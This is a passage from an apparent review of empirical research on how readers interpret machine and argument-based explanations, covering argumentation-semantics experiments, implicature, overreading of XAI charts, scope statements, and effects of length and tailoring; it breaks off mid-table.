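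In seven of the eight texts, the most popular answer was the one the formal theory predicted. But well over a third of the base texts' readers did not draw the predicted conclusion, even though these texts are about as simple as a conflict between arguments can be. Nearly all of these readers said they could not decide. If a system explained a decision this way, a designer who relied on the theory would be wrong about a large minority of its users.

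The experiment also had no version in which the two speakers disagreed and nothing favoured either of them. So it can't show how many readers chose BBB because of the stated preference and how many would have chosen it anyway.

#### Weather and cars

The base texts about the weather and the car have the same logical form and differ only in the names of the facts. Nine of 20 readers (45%) were undecided about the weather, and seven of 22 (32%) were undecided about the car. A statistical test across the four base texts found no reliable difference in the answers.

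Undecided readers of the car text mostly said that they lacked information, as in "I have two conflicting reports." Most undecided readers of the weather text cited something about the weather itself, as in "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." The reader added this premise, which was not in the text. It counted against both forecasters equally, so learning that one was more reliable than the other did not help much.

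Cerutti and colleagues use the term *collateral knowledge* for what readers already believe about a subject. These beliefs make it hard to predict from an explanation's logic what readers will conclude. Both groups of undecided readers gave the same answer, but they would need different explanations. More facts about the car might satisfy the people who lacked information, but more facts from a forecaster would do little to help someone who distrusts all forecasts.

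The new argument in the extended text also had a significant effect on answers about the car but not on those about the weather. With about 20 readers per text, this difference between the subjects could easily be chance, especially since answers shifted away from BBB for both.

#### Romance

Only four of the 25 readers (16%) of the extended text about romance were undecided, compared with 36 of the 59 readers (61%) of the other extended texts. Among readers of the romance text, 12 sided with AAA and nine with BBB, a difference of only three people.

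Cerutti and colleagues suggest two explanations. Romance is a subjective matter in which people have a lot at stake, so readers may judge it by their own views. Alternatively, the logical form may be responsible, because this extended text brought AAA back in a different way from the others:

- In the weather and car texts, the new argument was that the preference for BBB did not apply.
- In the political text, it attacked the evidence for BBB's conclusion.
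- In the romance text, it directly contradicted the preference for BBB.

The base texts provide a partial test of whether logical form alone explains readers' conclusions, because the texts about romance, the weather and the car all have the same form. The researchers asked readers how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that BBB was more trustworthy than AAA. The median rating was 6 for the weather and 6.5 for the car, but only 2 for romance. Readers also gave the romance statement a median of 2 for relevance to their conclusion. They had rejected the preference before any argument against it appeared, so the subject must have mattered.

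However, the subject alone does not explain the change between the two romance texts. Two of 16 readers chose AAA after reading the base text, compared with 12 of 25 after reading the extended text. The new argument is unlikely to have worked by weakening the preference for BBB, because median agreement with that preference was 2 for both texts. Perhaps readers took the new argument as a positive reason to believe AAA. If so, logical form would be part of the explanation after all, because readers could naturally interpret an argument that contradicts "BBB is more trustworthy" in this way, but not an argument that the comparison doesn't apply.

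The experiment cannot settle this, because only the romance text directly contradicted the preference. A follow-up could put a direct contradiction in the car text and one of the other kinds of argument in the romance text. If the form of the argument mattered most, readers of the car text would start taking sides.

The romance base text also shows that looking only at conclusions can mislead. Eleven of its 16 readers chose BBB, the best result for the theory in any of the eight texts. But at least eight readers must have rated the preference for BBB at 2 or lower, and only five did not choose BBB. So at least three of the 11 reached the predicted conclusion while rejecting the premise meant to lead them there. An experimenter who recorded only acceptance would have counted them as successes. The same three researchers had already concluded from their first results, in a workshop paper, *Formal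 Argumentation*, that the subject of an argument affects how people apply preferences.

For the robot, the corresponding preference is that a battery warning matters more than an unfinished inspection. A designer may think this too obvious to explain, but an operator who has seen dozens of false warnings might put the inspection first and read the same message as an argument for finishing it.

### Disagreement about what attacks what

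Cerutti and colleagues assumed that readers would recognise how the arguments related to one another. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, tested this by asking readers to describe the relations themselves. They received 156 responses about two dialogues on flu vaccines and discarded almost half for failing checks on language, attention and comprehension. This left 80 responses from 69 people, 40 for each dialogue.

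In one dialogue, the first speaker claims that hospital staff don't need flu shots, and the second replies that staff are exposed to the virus a lot. The first says a mask is enough because the virus is only airborne, and the second answers that it also spreads by touch. Finally, the first claims that the vaccine causes flu, and the second answers that it only has side effects that people can mistake for flu. The second speaker answers every claim, so should win under any of the usual argumentation semantics.

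After each step, people rated their agreement with every statement and explained their rating. They also said whether each statement was a reason for or against earlier ones, or was related in a way they could not specify.

Readers did not always see the relations that Polberg and Hunter intended, and some could tell that two statements were connected but not how. They also saw more support between statements than the formal theory allows. In Dung's framework, the statement that flu spreads by touch helps the case for vaccination only by defeating the claim about masks, but a reader could also take it as a direct reason to get vaccinated.

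This suggests another way for a reader to miss the expected conclusion. She may weigh the arguments exactly as the theory requires, but start from a different set of attacks. Polberg and Hunter propose dealing with this by assigning a probability to each possible version of the argument in the reader's mind. In their example, one argument attacks another, and a reader might have any of four versions in mind:

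| What the reader has in mind | Probability | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Both arguments and the attack | 0.09 | The attacker only |
| Both arguments, but no attack | 0.81 | Both |
| Only the attacker | 0.01 | The attacker |
| Only the other argument | 0.09 | The other argument |

The probability that the reader accepts the attacked argument is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though the theory rejects it whenever the reader notices the attack. These numbers are invented, but the same point applies to the robot. If the operator reads that a sensor has a fault but doesn't realise that the warning is based on that sensor, she has all the premises she needs but can't draw the conclusion.

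People in the study also relied on personal knowledge that they did not necessarily disclose, and learning a new fact did not always change their beliefs. Many people have firm opinions about flu vaccines, so the study may overstate how stubborn they would be about a sensor. Polberg and Hunter call their results indicative.

### Taking away what readers know

Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, regarded readers' knowledge of the world as interference. They criticised earlier studies, including one by Rahwan and colleagues and one of their own, for using familiar subjects. They instead used an imaginary island where some inhabitants lie about buried treasure. For example, Greg says that Hans is untrustworthy, Hans says that Irina is untrustworthy, and Irina says there is treasure near the northern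 tip. Readers know nothing else about these three people.

The 61 participants, all undergraduates, evaluated 60 arguments in 12 sets, with diagrams that showed which arguments attacked which. They marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided", discussed the set in small groups and then gave a final individual answer. Of the final answers, 87% were consistent with a few basic rules, such as rejecting an argument if one accepts an argument that attacks it. This is good evidence that people can reason as the theory requires, but the instructions had taught the participants how to do so with worked examples. Few people who read an explanation of a loan refusal have that instruction, a diagram and a group discussion to help them.

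Cramer and Guillaume compared the answers with six semantics. The two best predictors were grounded semantics and CF2, which evaluates groups of arguments linked by cycles of attack, one group at a time. Suppose three islanders stand in a circle, each accusing the next of lying, and all three also accuse a fourth. Preferred semantics leaves the fourth islander's argument undecided, because none of the accusers can defend himself. CF2 has three cases, each with a different accuser believed. The fourth islander is a liar in all three, so CF2 rejects his argument.

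| Semantics | Correct predictions, all 61 participants | Correct predictions, 27 participants with a more demanding strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |

The score for grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks, because grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, and answering "undecided" every time would match it on 80% of them. Cramer and Guillaume concluded that 22 participants had used a similar shortcut, choosing "undecided" whenever they saw some reason for doubt. Another 27 reasoned in a more demanding way, and the researchers set aside the remaining 12 because their answers were often inconsistent. The group of 27 excludes everyone whose consistent answers all matched grounded semantics, so CF2 was bound to look better than it otherwise would against grounded semantics in that group. CF2's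 lead over preferred semantics does not have this problem.

In the researchers' earlier study, which used simpler arguments about familiar things, grounded semantics predicted people's answers less well than the other two semantics did. The researchers think the harder task led more people to take the shortcut, but they did not test this. If they are right, an operator who is given the robot's full reasoning, with every conflict included, may give up on it and conclude only that the matter is uncertain.

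CF2 did worse on one set of arguments, with a circle of six attacks. Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, proposed a new semantics and justified it partly by formal principles and partly by an experiment on human judgements. This reverses the usual order, in which logicians first define a rule and somebody later checks whether people follow it.

### Degrees of belief

Most of these semantics sort arguments into a few categories, while readers have degrees of confidence. Toniolo, Norman and Oren, in *Enumerating preferred extensions*, examined whether the two are connected. Under the ordinary definitions, a conclusion that appears in one of six preferred extensions has the same status as one that appears in four of six, because both are credulously accepted. Toniolo and colleagues expected readers to find the more frequent conclusion more believable. They measured how often a conclusion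 φ appears with a ratio:

μ(φ) = number of preferred extensions that contain φ ÷ total number of preferred extensions

They recruited 420 people in the United States and called the extensions "possible worlds". One text gave facts and rules about a man named Joe, followed by three possible worlds. Joe was a Republican in one of them, so the ratio was 1/3. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to believe that Joe was a Republican.

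Belief rose with the ratio, but the correlation was only 0.29. The correlation was 0.28 for a similar question about the share of messages in a stream that reported the same fact. This suggests that people treated possible worlds much as they treat ordinary frequencies. In another version, the statement included its own probability, such as a 90% chance that Joe was a Republican. Belief correlated more strongly with the product of that probability and the ratio (here 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3) than with either number alone, again with a correlation of 0.29.

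Correlations of this size leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Toniolo and colleagues suspected that the subject of the scenario explained some of it, though their text and their table of results are inconsistent about which version of the task it affected. Participants could also see a list of all the possible worlds and count them, which would be unusual in an explanation of a real decision.

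Formal research has since moved further towards numerical strengths. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) describes *gradual semantics*, in which each argument starts with a strength that its supporters raise and its attackers lower until the values settle. It applies the method to ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Most earlier work had used small, hand-made sets of arguments, partly because it is unclear what strength an argument should start with. Collateral knowledge makes this harder to decide, since a reader who believes that all weather forecasts are inaccurate would give a forecast a lower starting strength than a reader who doesn't.

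*GRASP* (2026) introduces a method for ranking the formal strength of arguments by their place in a network of attacks and defences, but states that the ranking does not predict whether a person will find an argument convincing. This caution seems justified, given the results of the experiments with readers.

### Physicians and machine-made arguments

In the experiments above, researchers wrote the arguments by hand and usually attributed them to imaginary people. For *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues instead generated arguments from a diagnostic model and showed them to eight physicians specialising in neurology and epilepsy at two German hospitals. Each physician read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. This can result from an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic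 seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has a psychological cause.

The model was a Bayesian network, which represents how risk factors, diseases and symptoms make one another more or less probable. For each diagnosis, the researchers filled in three templates:

| Type of argument | Form | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Because the patient has these two features, diagnosis X is most likely | The features that most influenced the model's prediction |
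| Counterfactual | If these two features had been different, the diagnosis would most likely have been Y | Changes to the input that would change the prediction |
| Exclusion | Because the patient has these two features, diagnosis Y can most likely be ruled out | Evidence against each alternative diagnosis |

The physicians found the attribution arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They gave all three types lower marks for completeness, and most said they would not use a similar explanation with a colleague. In interviews afterwards, they explained that they knew nothing about how reliable the model or its explanations were. They also objected to getting the same types of argument for every case, simple or ambiguous.

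High plausibility ratings deserve some caution. When medical experts had not marked the model's most influential features as relevant to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced them with less influential features that the experts had marked. This could easily make an argument more convincing to a physician while hiding the medically odd features the model had relied on, which the physician would have needed to see to catch a mistake.

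The study did not measure whether the arguments changed anyone's conclusion. The physicians gave their own diagnosis before they saw any arguments, and all agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. With eight participants, even the differences between types of argument are tentative.

The physicians' own explanations help make sense of their reluctance. They often ruled out other diagnoses, just as the exclusion template did, yet they rated the machine's version poorly. One physician, drawing on the whole case report, wrote that the history and the description of the seizure were typical and that nothing pointed to another diagnosis. The template used two features to rule out each alternative, but Liedeker and colleagues note that doctors cannot reliably tell these conditions apart by whether a single symptom is present. The physicians may have hesitated to repeat the arguments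 because the stated premises were too weak to support the conclusion, even when they knew it was right.

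## What do readers conclude that the explanation never said?

The physicians may have held back because they could see that two features weren't enough to rule out a diagnosis. Readers often draw a conclusion without noticing that the stated reasons don't fully support it, as the robot's operator does if she infers from the faulty sensor that the battery is full.

### From a faulty sensor to a full battery

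The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people communicate more than their words mean. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver assumes the garage is open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the answer would not help him. Grice called such an unstated message an *implicature*. It depends on the listener assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which includes mentioning what is relevant and giving as much information as the listener needs.

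The operator may reason in the same way. If a colleague told her that the sensor was faulty and went on with the inspection, she could reasonably expect that he had checked the battery by other means, or would have warned her if he hadn't. She would be wrong to expect this of the robot, which has no other reading of the charge.

Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself. The passer-by could add that the garage is probably shut. Likewise, the robot's message could continue "the battery's charge is unknown" without contradiction, so the original text did not entail that the battery was full.

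Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, studied what listeners learn from statements of the form "E because C". In their example, Suzy needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is good at one and bad at the other, but not which. When Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate can guess that anatomy was her weak subject, because people prefer to mention the more surprising cause when an outcome needed two. When either cause would have been enough, people tend to mention the more ordinary one.

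In two experiments, Kirfel and colleagues found that people draw conclusions from which cause an explanation mentions. Participants who knew how the causes combined inferred whether the mentioned cause was normal, and those who knew whether it was normal inferred how the causes combined.

Such inferences are reliable only if the writer of the explanation picks causes as people do. Software that reports whichever factor made the largest numerical contribution picks them differently. A loan applicant who reads "because of your income" may conclude that her income is unusually low, even though the software would list income first for nearly everyone.

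The operator could also conclude that the battery is full by assuming something the explanation never said, for example that a robot continues only if it has enough charge. Since this robot is continuing, she would infer that it has enough. Her logic is valid, but the premise she added is false for this robot. The readers who distrusted all weather forecasts similarly added a premise of their own.

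She might also generalise from one such message. She could decide that this robot always checks its sensors before it acts on a warning, or that it never turns back near the end of a tunnel. Both rules fit the single case she has seen. Researchers call an explanation of one decision *local* and an explanation of the system's overall behaviour *global*. Readers often treat a local explanation as if it were global.

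### What 200 readers made of four explanations

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, published in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, measured how often people read too much into an explanation. The researchers recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported negligible or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants imagined a home health system that uses measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease.

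For 101 participants, the predictions came from a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. For the other 99, they came from a decision tree, a branching series of tests. Both models are simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could guarantee that every explanation was faithful. An inaccurate explanation therefore could not have caused a participant's mistake.

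Each person saw four types of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two statements true or false.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Statement left open | Correct on explicated information | Correct on unspecified information |
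|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A chart of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary | These two measurements influenced the result most | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall | Higher BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | A sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction | The two measurements in the sentence influenced the result most | 53% | 39% |
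| Model architecture | The equation or tree itself | A particular measurement influenced this result most | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures come from the study's regression coefficients, which also reproduce the percentages for explicated information. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. Participants did worse than that on unspecified information for three of the four types, which suggests that something drew them towards a definite answer.

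"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Combined with the table, this means that they chose it for roughly 28% of the statements that the explanation left open and 19% of those that it settled, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart. Participants who did well on the information that the explanation gave were not reliably better at spotting what it left open.

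One participant might read a counterfactual explanation saying that the prediction would have been low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. This leaves open whether glucose and BMI influenced the result more than any other measurement. A third measurement could have contributed more to the high risk, even if changing these two was the shortest way to a different prediction. But a reader who expects the explanation to mention only what is relevant may naturally conclude that glucose and BMI mattered most.

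Participants had to do some reasoning even about the explicated information. One false statement was that lowering BMI to 29 would have been enough without changing glucose. To reject it, participants had to use a note that described the change to both measurements as the smallest possible. If lowering BMI alone had been enough, the smallest change would not have included glucose. The 53% therefore reflects some reasoning as well as reading, and the boundary between explicated and unspecified information is not completely sharp.

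#### Confident misreadings

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 72 for explicated information and 67 for unspecified information, so they had some sense that questions about unspecified information were harder. For all four types of explanation, people who answered correctly about explicated information were significantly more confident than people who didn't.

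The pattern reversed for unspecified information, where people who wrongly gave a definite answer tended to be more confident than people who saw that they could not tell. The difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture, but not for the decision surface or the counterfactual. The evidence of overconfidence therefore comes from a bar chart and from the models themselves, and doesn't show that the explanation in words had the same effect.

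#### Does easier reading cause more overreading?

The researchers concluded that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but most of the evidence for this comes from how readers treated the counterfactual. Participants found the decision surface and the bar chart easiest to understand, and they overread both more than the counterfactual. But they found the model architecture hardest of all, and they also overread it significantly more than the counterfactual. In the regression, neither chart differed reliably from the architecture on unspecified information.

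The counterfactual was also the only explanation written as a sentence, so the study cannot show whether people read less into it because of its content or because it was in words. The researchers chose the usual medium for each type of explanation, which made the materials realistic but the comparison harder to interpret.

The answer options also make the results harder to interpret, because a confused reader can choose "cannot infer" and get credit for recognising a limit. Participants did rate the counterfactual as harder to understand and less detailed than either chart. The option may also have made everyone more careful by reminding them that some questions had no answer. A letter refusing a loan contains no such reminder, so its readers may do worse.

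A conclusion the explanation doesn't support can still be true. Someone who answered that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk of diabetes was probably relying on general knowledge, and may have been right about the model. But a reader who assumes the model matches her own beliefs won't notice when it doesn't, which is when scrutiny is most useful.

### The feeling of understanding

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, describes the *illusion of explanatory depth* as people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts classic work by Rozenblit and Keil in which people felt that they knew how bicycles and zips worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail.

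In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion among users of explainable AI. Their explanations were local, meaning that they showed how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, participants felt they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* adds that they had drawn conclusions about the model as a whole from these local explanations. That inference can be wrong, because a feature that lowered one applicant's score may have little effect on another's, or may even raise it. People can also misjudge text that looks like a direct record of reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 readers identified which steps depended on which barely more often than chance.

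In 2026 interviews with Xuan and colleagues, nine people explained how they made such inferences about credit decisions. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the ones that mattered most to the original score. One reasoned that if a feature needed to increase, it "must have contributed negatively to the result before". All nine assumed that the curves for one applicant would hold for others.

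The interviewers then showed three different explanations side by side on a dashboard. Together, these contained the answer to every question, but they did not reliably correct the mistakes. One participant had inferred each feature's importance from a chart that did not show it. The chart of feature contributions seemed to match this inference, and the participant took the match as confirmation that the first chart had been the right one to use. Others ignored whatever they could not reconcile with their first interpretation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* mentions research on "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding. The first participant's reasoning looks like an example.

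### From the model to the world

A reader who understands what would change an AI system's prediction can still draw the wrong conclusion about what would change the outcome itself. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with text-only explanations. Participants imagined that their friend Tom wanted to increase his salary. Some learned that an AI system had predicted he earned less than £30,000. Another group learned this too and read a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

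Participants answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. One was whether people with the factor would also have higher salaries. The other was whether they would recommend that Tom get an office plant, or rent a penthouse, "with the hope of increasing his salary".

Among 93 participants, those who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either those who knew only the prediction or a control group who had heard nothing about an AI system. But their ratings of how well the factors predicted salary were not significantly higher than those of the group who knew only the prediction. The counterfactuals seem to have changed their beliefs about what would raise a salary, but not about what tends to accompany a high one. Tešić and Hahn found the same difference in a second experiment with 271 people.

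The overall effect in the first experiment was small, and it did not appear for the two factors that people already believed in, an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors. It is more worrying that the effect did appear for factors such as office plants, because an explanation that can make buying a plant seem like slightly better career advice could presumably also make less obvious mistakes seem like better advice.

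The setting may have encouraged the mistake. Participants were looking for ways to help Tom, so they may have read the system's sentences as a reply, assumed the reply was relevant, and taken it as advice. The experiment does not show whether people would draw the same causal conclusions from a counterfactual they read for another purpose.

The purpose also determines whether acting on the counterfactual makes sense. If a bank's software would approve a loan for someone with an extra savings account, opening one may get the applicant the loan without making her any better able to repay it. Tom has even less reason to act on his counterfactual, because the AI system only predicts his salary and his employer decides it.

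### Telling readers what the explanation leaves open

One remedy is to cancel the implicature with a *statement of scope*, which tells readers what they cannot conclude from an explanation. Tešić and Hahn tested one in their second experiment. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not the causes of higher salaries. Among people who had read the counterfactuals, the note significantly weakened their recommendations, to a level not reliably different from that of people who had seen only the prediction.

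This is good evidence that a short warning can help readers avoid drawing a mistaken conclusion from a written explanation. But the experimenters knew which mistake they would measure, wrote the warning to address it, and reminded participants of the warning before they answered. Designers of real systems would have to guess which mistakes their readers will make.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that an explanation omits too much to list in practice, and that a long list would overwhelm readers. A warning also leaves readers without the information they wanted. They propose adding a *complementary explanation*, chosen to supply the information that people are likely to infer wrongly from the first.

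Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of a heart attack. If an explanation shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual could show that the smallest change needed to alter the prediction is to lower blood pressure and exercise more. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might conclude that blood pressure and exercise had contributed most. With both explanations, the patient can distinguish what produced the prediction from what would change it.

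The proposal has four criteria for a good pair. The second explanation should be new, may differ in its level of detail, should avoid repetition and should share enough context with the first for readers to connect them. Three quantities express the balance:

- H(X), the amount of intelligible information in explanation X;
- I(X;Y), the information that explanations X and Y share, which should be low but not zero;
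- IG(Y,X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y), the new information that Y adds to X.

The symbols resemble those of information theory, but the proposal suggests possible measures of H, such as the length of an explanation or the number of features in it, without settling on one. In practice the formulas seem to be a way of organising a designer's judgement. The 2025 paper left tests with readers to future work.

#### A test with 316 readers

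Xuan and colleagues ran such a test in 2026. Participants saw one of two charts about a credit score, either a bar chart of each feature's contribution or curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied. They were in one of three groups:

- The **baseline** group saw the chart with a brief note on what it communicated.
- The **scope** group could also question a chatbot. If a question went beyond the chart, the chatbot explained why the chart could not answer it.
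- The **scope and complement** group had a chatbot that did this and then supplied another explanation that could answer the question.

All participants then answered ten questions about new applicants, without a chatbot. The right answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of correct answers to those six.

| Chart | Baseline | Scope | Scope and complement |
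|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each feature | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves for each feature | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Every increase from one column to the next was statistically significant. The chatbot groups also scored higher on the four questions that could be answered from the chart. For the chart of contributions, those scores rose from 67.6% in the baseline group to 79.2% with scope alone and 80.4% with both. They would have fallen if the chatbot groups had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often because their chatbots pointed out limits.

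Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice rather than from the remedies themselves. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the baseline group, and had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Extra practice is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two chatbot groups, which spent similar amounts of time. Even with both remedies, participants missed more than a third of the limits.

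The large study did not test complementary explanations without statements of scope. The only evidence on using them alone comes from the nine interviews, in which people often kept their mistaken interpretation even when a dashboard and a simpler chatbot supplied the missing information. The study also did not test whether either remedy works when the original explanation is a paragraph of text.

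People who saw the chart of contributions with only a statement of its limits rated it as less detailed than the baseline group did, although the chart was the same. Adding the complementary explanation raised the rating again. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction might remove the statement of limits because of the lower rating.

The chatbot avoids a long list of warnings by giving them only in response to questions. In the study, 77.5% of questions went beyond the chart, so it had many chances to give one. But an operator who already believes that the battery is full has no reason to ask about it, so the chatbot would never correct her.

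The robot also can't give a complementary explanation of the charge, because its only reading comes from a sensor it has classified as faulty. It could add "The battery's charge is unknown" to every message of this kind without being asked, so that the operator knows someone has to check the charge.

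## How do order, length, detail and expressed certainty change what readers conclude?

Adding "The battery's charge is unknown" to the robot's message gives the operator a fact she needs. It also makes the message longer and less certain, and the designer has to decide where to put it. Length, expressed certainty and position can each affect readers separately from the fact itself. Readers can also become more confident in an answer without understanding it better, or agree with it more without becoming more confident.

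### Length

*An Empirical Study of the Influence of Argument Conciseness on Argument Effectiveness* (Carenini and Moore, 2000) compared short and long arguments that a program had written in favour of a house. The 30 participants rated how much they cared about features such as location and quality in a questionnaire, then used software with interactive charts to choose their four favourite houses from a larger set. The software designed a new house to suit each person's preferences and announced that it had come on the market. Ten people got only the announcement, ten also got a concise argument, and ten also got a longer one. All 30 could see the facts about the new house in the charts, so the arguments added no new facts.

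The program chose what to mention by calculating how strongly each feature bore on the reader's opinion:

strength = w × max(v, 1 − v)

Here w is how much the feature matters to the reader, and v is how much she likes this house's version of it, from 0 to 1. Suppose her view of a location depends 40% on the neighbourhood and 60% on the distance to a park, and she gives this neighbourhood 0.3 and this distance 0.8. The neighbourhood has a strength of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the park 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The formula uses 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the neighbourhood because a feature she dislikes can matter as much as one she likes.

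The program mentioned a feature if its strength exceeded μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the strengths of the features being compared. Lowering k adds weaker evidence. In pilot tests, the concise setting (k = −0.3) included about 10 of the 19 available pieces of evidence, and the longer setting (k = −1) about 16.

Carenini and Moore measured success by how much people liked the new house compared with the houses on their final list. They subtracted the list's average rating from the new house's rating and divided by the standard deviation of the list's ratings. For example, a new house rated 7, on a list with ratings of 8, 7, 7 and 5, scores about 0.2.

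The average agreement score was 0.88 with the concise argument, 0.05 with the longer one and 0.25 with no argument. The score was significantly higher with the concise argument than in the other two conditions, which did not differ reliably from each other. The six weaker pieces of evidence added in the longer argument apparently cancelled the benefit of the first ten. People's confidence that they had chosen the best houses did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment did not test understanding.

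"Effective" in this experiment means persuasive. The software designed every new house to suit its reader, so being persuaded was usually in the reader's interest. The experiment didn't test whether a concise argument would be just as persuasive for an unsuitable house.

#### When longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found an effect in the other direction. In their second experiment, 179 people read language models' answers to trivia questions or to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some answers came with only a statement of certainty, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" (a median of nine words). Others added a short explanation (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long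 one (64 to 115 words).

People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still if the explanation was long. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. The factor was over 100 for short explanations against none, and 25 for long against short. The researchers count anything above 10 as strong evidence.

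Longer explanations changed people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

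Steyvers and colleagues concluded that people read superficially and used length as a cue. They may well be right, but the long explanations also contained more reasons. It is sensible to treat more reasons as a sign of better support, even though doing so didn't help people here. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to pad a short explanation with words that added no reasons.

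The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Their results may be opposite because people choosing a house could judge the evidence for themselves. They knew what they wanted and could see that the fifteenth point about a house was weak. Most people reading about physics or law could not evaluate the reasons, so they had little to judge by except how the explanation looked. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%.

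If this is right, the effect of a message's length depends on what the robot's operator knows. A technician who has worked with the sensor might find a long message unconvincing if most of it covered minor points, while a new operator might find the same message reassuring.

### Tailoring to the reader

The companion paper, *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument*, used the same house-choosing software to test whether it helps to fit the argument to its reader. Some people read an argument based on their own preferences, while others read one for an imaginary average person who cared equally about everything.

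Tailoring changes the order and wording of an argument as well as the selection of facts. The program wrote arguments for the same house for two real users. One began with the location and called the quality of the house "good", while the other began with the quality and called it "excellent". Neither word is false, since each describes the house by the reader's own standards, but readers who compared the arguments might wonder whether they described the same house.

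The new house scored 0.88 with the tailored argument, 0.33 with the average one and 0.25 with none. The tailored argument did significantly better than both of the others. Confidence again did not differ significantly. The scores for the tailored argument and for no argument are the same as in the experiment on length, so the two experiments probably shared the 20 people in those two groups. If so, the results are not independent, and the same ten unusually enthusiastic readers could have produced both.

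People who read the tailored argument also spent less time exploring the houses afterwards, averaging 2 minutes 44 seconds compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds for those who got no argument. Saving time may be welcome in house-hunting, but in a system that needs human scrutiny, it could mean that people check the best-tailored explanations least.

Tintarev and Masthoff found that tailored descriptions of films and cameras were less helpful, but they measured a different outcome. They tested whether people's first judgement held up once they knew more about the item, whereas Carenini and Moore measured how much people liked the house after reading about it. A tailored text can make readers like an item more and still make their first judgement less likely to hold up, because it leaves out facts they did not expect to care about. For example, a robot that tailored its explanation to an operator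 who cared most about finishing on time might mention only the two remaining sections, so she would never see the outdated claim about the sensor.

### Detail

A designer can add detail by giving more reasons or by saying more about each one. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) varied these separately, calling them *completeness* and *soundness*, terms from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues. Completeness is how many of the relevant reasons an explanation includes. Soundness is how accurately and specifically each reason describes the system, so a simplified account has low soundness.

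The researchers, at Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte, worked on underwater vehicles that operators cannot see and can contact only intermittently. Their 21 participants, all experts on such vehicles, each watched three videos of a mission in which an operator questions the system through a chat window. In one video, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. Seven people saw each version of the answers and rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations helped them understand.

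| Version | First answer about the spiralling vehicle | Helped me understand how vehicles work | Helped me understand what they were doing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
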